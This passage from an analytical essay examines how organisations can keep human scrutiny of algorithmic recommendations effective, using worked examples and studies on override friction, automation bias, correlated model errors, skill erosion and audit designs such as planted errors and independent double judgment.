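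The invented rates for free overriding are fairly realistic. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person's own judgment, people adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. Right advice that contradicted the person made up 21% of all cases, and wrong advice that did so made up 13%. Assuming that people who already agreed with the AI stayed with their answer, they corrected about

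0.80 × 13 ÷ 23 ≈ 45%

of its errors and spoiled about

0.66 × 21 ÷ 77 ≈ 18%

of its right answers.

### Who benefits from friction?

A simple model of a single decision shows why friction helps some people and harms others. Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and overriding costs the planner *c* in effort, measured on the same scale. She can expect 1 − *p* if she follows the recommendation and *p* − *c* if she overrides it, so she overrides when

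p − c > 1 − p, or p > (1 + c) ÷ 2

Without friction, she overrides whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If *c* is 0.2, she overrides only when she is at least 60% sure it is wrong.

Suppose she is well calibrated, meaning that when she thinks a recommendation has a 55% chance of being wrong, it is wrong 55% of the time. Friction then stops her from overriding when she puts that chance between 50% and 60%, where overriding would have helped more often than it hurt. In 100 cases at 55%, she would be right 55 times by overriding but is right only 45 times by following. Friction therefore prevents only overrides that would help on average, starting with those that would help least.

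An overconfident planner overstates the chance that the recommendation is wrong by some amount *b*. She overrides when *p* + *b* exceeds (1 + *c*) ÷ 2, which means that the true chance at which she starts to override is

(1 + c) ÷ 2 − b

The best value for this is one half, which it reaches when *c* = 2*b*. If she believes there is a 65% chance of error when the true figure is 50%, *b* is 0.15 and the best value of *c* is 0.3. Any more friction would prevent some useful overrides. A company that also counts the planner's time would usually choose less friction, because friction takes up her time whenever she still overrides.

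When a planner trusts the software too much, *b* and the best cost are both negative, so the company should make overriding easier than following, for example by asking for a reason when she accepts a recommendation.

A company can't observe *b*, but it can look at the overrides that friction removes. In the worked example, friction removed 140 overrides, of which only 20 would have been right. Those planners were very overconfident, so friction helped. If more than half of the removed overrides would have been right, the friction was too strong. A single setting will rarely suit a whole department, since it may be too weak for some planners and too strong for others.

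The one-half threshold applies only if both kinds of error are equally harmful. If leaving a wrong recommendation in place does *k* times as much harm as overriding a right one, a planner who faces no friction should override when *p* exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). With *k* = 6, she should override at anything above about 14%, so her overrides could be worthwhile overall even if most of them were wrong.

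Some organisations limit the number of overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) models a case worker who has a fixed number to use before a deadline. Using one now means not having it for a later case, so the best threshold for overriding depends on how many overrides and how much time remain. In records from homelessness services, overrides clustered early in the calendar and shifted when places became available. The disadvantage is that two people with identical cases may get different decisions because they applied in different weeks.

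### Fear of being wrong against the advice

Writing a reason takes the same effort whether the override turns out right or wrong, whereas blame usually comes only after a mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who suffers an extra loss when she departs from the recommendation and is wrong. For example, a judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice gets into trouble only if the defendant goes on to commit a crime. They also show that loss aversion can produce the same behaviour even without the threat of punishment, if people treat the recommended action as their reference point.

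If the extra loss is *d*, a person in the simple model above overrides when *p* exceeds (1 + *d*) ÷ (2 + *d*). When a mistake against the advice feels three times as bad as any other (*d* = 2), she overrides only above 75%. The threshold stays below 100% however large *d* becomes, so somebody who is certain will still override. With friction, however, even a person who is certain gives up once *c* reaches 1. Doctors in the halted drug-alert trial whose patients needed both drugs were close to this position.

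McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this fear makes people follow recommendations at least as often as they would without it, and that their decisions get no better, and usually get worse, for the organisation. In some settings, any recommendation would be worse than none.

One of their examples shows why. A case is bad if two numbers, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, add up to 1 or more. The person sees one number, and the algorithm sees the other and reports only whether it is above one half. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the person and the algorithm would each be wrong in 25% of cases on their own. A person who combines her number sensibly with the recommendation is wrong in 12.5%. If mistakes made against the recommendation feel three times as bad to her as mistakes made by following it, the figure rises to 15.6%. As her fear grows further, it approaches 25%, because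 she comes closer to following every recommendation regardless of her own number.

These results don't show that making people reluctant to override is always harmful, because the person in the model judges probabilities correctly and, apart from her fear of being wrong, wants what the organisation wants. She is like the well-calibrated planner, whose decisions friction can only make worse. Some fear of being wrong might improve an overconfident planner's decisions, just as some friction would.

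McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing what the algorithm recommends. If judges are too afraid to release people against a recommendation to detain, the algorithm should recommend detention less often than it would if it made the decisions itself. It could also return "don't know" in borderline cases, or withhold its score. Decision-makers can then use their own information, but McLaughlin and Spiess assume in their model that people interpret the missing advice correctly. Clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues seemed to misinterpret it, since they left more patients untreated when the tool withheld a rating.

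### Why experience may not settle the matter

Overconfident people may never get the chance to learn from their mistakes, according to de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*. In their model, a person supervises a machine that makes repeated recommendations, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and finds out whether the machine was right only if she acts. A biopsy shows whether the patient has cancer, but a doctor who decides against one gets no result and learns nothing about the machine.

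*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* identifies two ways a decision maker can fail to learn whether a machine is better than she is. She may hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine but never dismissing it completely, or she may come to believe that it is better than she is when it isn't. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* points out that people who keep overriding an algorithm may therefore have seen too little evidence, rather than distrusting machines.

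If software recommends a biopsy and friction makes doctors follow the advice, they get more laboratory results and learn more about the software. If it recommends against a biopsy and friction makes them follow that advice, they get fewer results, and only doctors who override it discover the cancers it missed. Friction can thus speed up learning about one kind of error and slow it down for the other. De Véricourt and Gurkan used a mathematical model, so their results show that such failures can happen but not how common they are.

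### Would anyone notice a failing model?

Counting errors over one month also doesn't show what happens when the software gets worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a model that hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it independently, its area under the curve was only 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Its risk estimates had also become less accurate across patients as a group, and routine use had not revealed this. A doctor may notice a warning that is obviously wrong for one patient, but she is unlikely to notice if only 10% of the patients rated at "20% risk" now develop sepsis.

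Fewer overrides don't necessarily make such a failure harder to spot. Suppose the soup company's software starts to be wrong 20% of the time instead of 10%. At the rates in the worked example, overrides per 1,000 recommendations rise from 200 to 233 without friction and from 60 to 87 with it. Chance alone would typically move the count by about 13 without friction and about 8 with it. A manager would therefore find the increase slightly easier to see with friction, because friction has removed many overrides that had nothing to do with the software's errors.

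The manager would be much worse off if the planners had stopped checking the recommendations. If planners correct only 5% of wrong recommendations and spoil 1% of right ones, a doubling of wrong recommendations from 100 to 200 per 1,000 raises overrides only from 14 to 18, and chance alone would typically move the count by about 4. For detecting such a change through overrides, a default that planners can accept without reading is more dangerous than a required reason that makes them selective.

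### One error in many places

When many people follow the same software, they make the same mistakes. Suppose the soup company orders 100 kinds of soup and each forecast is off by 100 cases. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the total order is typically off by 100 × √100 = 1,000 cases. If all the forecasts are too high for the same reason, such as a warm winter, the total is 10,000 cases too high.

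Overrides can help here even when they make individual forecasts worse. Suppose that the planners' own estimates are typically off by 200 cases, in unrelated ways, and that each planner settles halfway between the forecast and her own estimate. The typical error for a single soup rises from 100 cases to

√(50² + 100²) ≈ 112

but the error in the total falls from 10,000 to about 5,100. A company that scored the planners soup by soup would conclude that they were doing harm, and might tell them to stop.

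*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the argument that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off, because its failures are correlated. The danger most often cited is that one algorithm could shut the same applicants out of every job or loan. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using a single algorithm raises this risk, and argues that the loss of information is a more compelling objection.

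Switching to a different supplier may not restore much variety. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three language models, each from a different company and all since superseded, for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. At that correlation, averaging the forecasts of three equally accurate, unbiased forecasters reduces the typical error by only 8%, compared with 32% at a correlation of 0.2, which is in the range Spiro gives for human crowds.

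The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how far the models share flaws. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast misses in the same direction, so even excellent forecasters would have correlated errors. But the models did all tend to overestimate the chance that events would happen, and all three were clearly less accurate than the combined forecasts of people on Metaculus, the forecasting site that supplied the questions.

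Spiro also checked whether people had absorbed the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the human forecasts later moved towards what the models would have predicted, but movement towards the correct answer explained nearly all of this. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are probably among the people least likely to copy a chatbot, so the finding is weak evidence that ordinary users don't absorb such errors. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) lists conditions that determine whether shared advice makes decisions converge, including how similar the models' answers are, how many people consult them, and how closely people act on the advice, which a default directly affects.

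### Do people lose the skill to override?

A planner who rarely works out her own forecast may become worse at forecasting. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths. According to the American College of Gastroenterology (2025), 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of those done without it in the three months after.

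A loss of skill is one explanation, but the study only compares two periods, and the patients or the workload may have changed between them. Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* reports that the detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, which was also lower than the doctors' rate before AI was introduced. Since this kind of software raised detection in randomised trials, something besides the doctors' skill may have pushed the rates down.

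*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, found no decline in detection without AI. It followed one centre for three years after detection software was installed in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who had found many adenomas before the software arrived kept improving without it, while the others showed no significant change. The Polish doctors also continued to do some examinations without AI, so practice in the rooms without it may not explain why the Japanese doctors' detection did not decline.

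Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, provides stronger causal evidence from randomised trials with 1,222 people. AI help improved performance on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. When participants later worked without it, they did significantly worse than people who had not had the help, and were more likely to give up. These effects appeared after brief use, so they may reflect lower motivation more than lost ability, and they don't show what happens to a skill a professional has built over twenty years.

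None of these studies tested a default or a required reason. They make it plausible that people who follow advice without working through the case will get worse at catching errors in the advice, but they give no basis for estimating how much worse.

### When final decisions become training data

Companies often use people's final decisions to grade their software and train the next version. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which an AI suggests labels for thousands of documents, people review the labels, and the reviewed labels are used to train later systems. If reviewers miss an error, the next system learns it as correct, which Levy and colleagues feared would happen with their medical notes.

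The worked example shows how misleading such data can be. If the soup company treats the planners' final decisions as correct, every override counts as an error by the software. The software then seems to be wrong 20% of the time under free overriding and 6% with friction, although its true error rate is 10% in both cases.

Friction also changes which errors end up in the data. Under free overriding, the final decisions contain 50 of the software's errors and 150 mistakes by planners. With friction, they contain 70 of the software's errors and 30 mistakes by planners. The data collected with friction has fewer errors overall but is a worse guide to the software's weaknesses. A new model trained on it can average out the planners' mistakes if they are scattered at random, but it will tend to reproduce the software's errors because they follow a pattern.

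Recommendations can also change the outcomes that companies use to check them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) calls this "performative prediction" and gives the example of algorithms that estimate house prices. Their estimates influence real prices, which then feed into later estimates. The soup company has the same problem when it makes too little. If the forecast is 1,400 cases and the factory makes 1,400, but customers would have bought 1,700, the company records sales of 1,400 and the forecast looks perfect. If a planner had overridden the forecast upwards, the company would have seen the extra demand.

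### Keeping some scrutiny, and paying for it

The easiest improvement is to report separately the share of wrong recommendations that people correct and the share of right ones that they wrongly override. Both figures depend on knowing the right answer, which is easy to establish for soup sales but impossible for defendants who stayed in jail. The correction rate also needs a lot of data. If 10% of recommendations are wrong, a company has to check 1,000 decisions to find 100 wrong recommendations, and a correction rate of 50% among those 100 would still have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

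The company can get the same information faster by mixing recommendations it knows are wrong with the real ones and counting how many its staff catch. It needs only 100 of these planted errors for the same precision, and it learns whether people are paying attention even when the software is nearly always right. But if the planners miss half, somebody has to stop 50 bad orders before they reach the factory. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Staff who know about them may become suspicious of sound recommendations, so the company should watch whether the spoiling rate goes up.

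Companies that use language models to grade other AI systems face a similar problem, because people have to check the grades. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a model and a human reviewer label the same customer conversation separately. If they disagree, another reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the model's reasoning. Senior staff audit a sample of these decisions. The company also tests its reviewers and models on reference cases with established answers, which it keeps renewing because they go out of date. All this checking takes skilled people's time.

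Berger and colleagues tested a stricter version in which nobody sees the AI's answer. A person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by pairing judgments that people had already made without AI. In all ten datasets, this arrangement was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The result supports a similar arrangement proposed by Agudo and colleagues.

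The improvement did not come from catching more of the AI's errors. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. Compared with showing people the advice, the procedure was right 10.4 points more often when the AI was right and 11.9 points less often when it was wrong. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, the advantage would disappear if a missed correction cost about

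(0.77 × 10.4) ÷ (0.23 × 11.9) ≈ 2.9

times as much as a spoiled decision. People who judge independently can still find the same cases difficult as the AI does. The procedure also needed a second person in 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In return, everyone keeps practising, and the organisation keeps a record of judgments that the AI hasn't influenced.

A company that can't do this for every case can withhold the advice in a random share of them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. Their performance improved when the AI was very confident and worsened when it was uncertain. They gave the predictions too little weight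 and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although both came partly from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that most cases would be better left either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. A hospital that showed the predictions for every patient could not have found this out, because it would have had no unaided readings for comparison.

Random selection matters because planners who choose which cases to judge without advice will probably pick the easy ones. Withholding advice also leads to more errors. Suppose the soup company uses friction and withholds the recommendation in 50 of its 1,000 decisions, and unaided planners are wrong 30% of the time. They make 15 errors in those 50 cases instead of about 5, which brings the company's total to 110, still far fewer than the 200 under free overriding. A hospital might not accept ten more errors to get better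 information. It could instead use a two-step workflow in the selected cases, which would keep the independent judgment and most of the protection against errors but take a few extra minutes per case.
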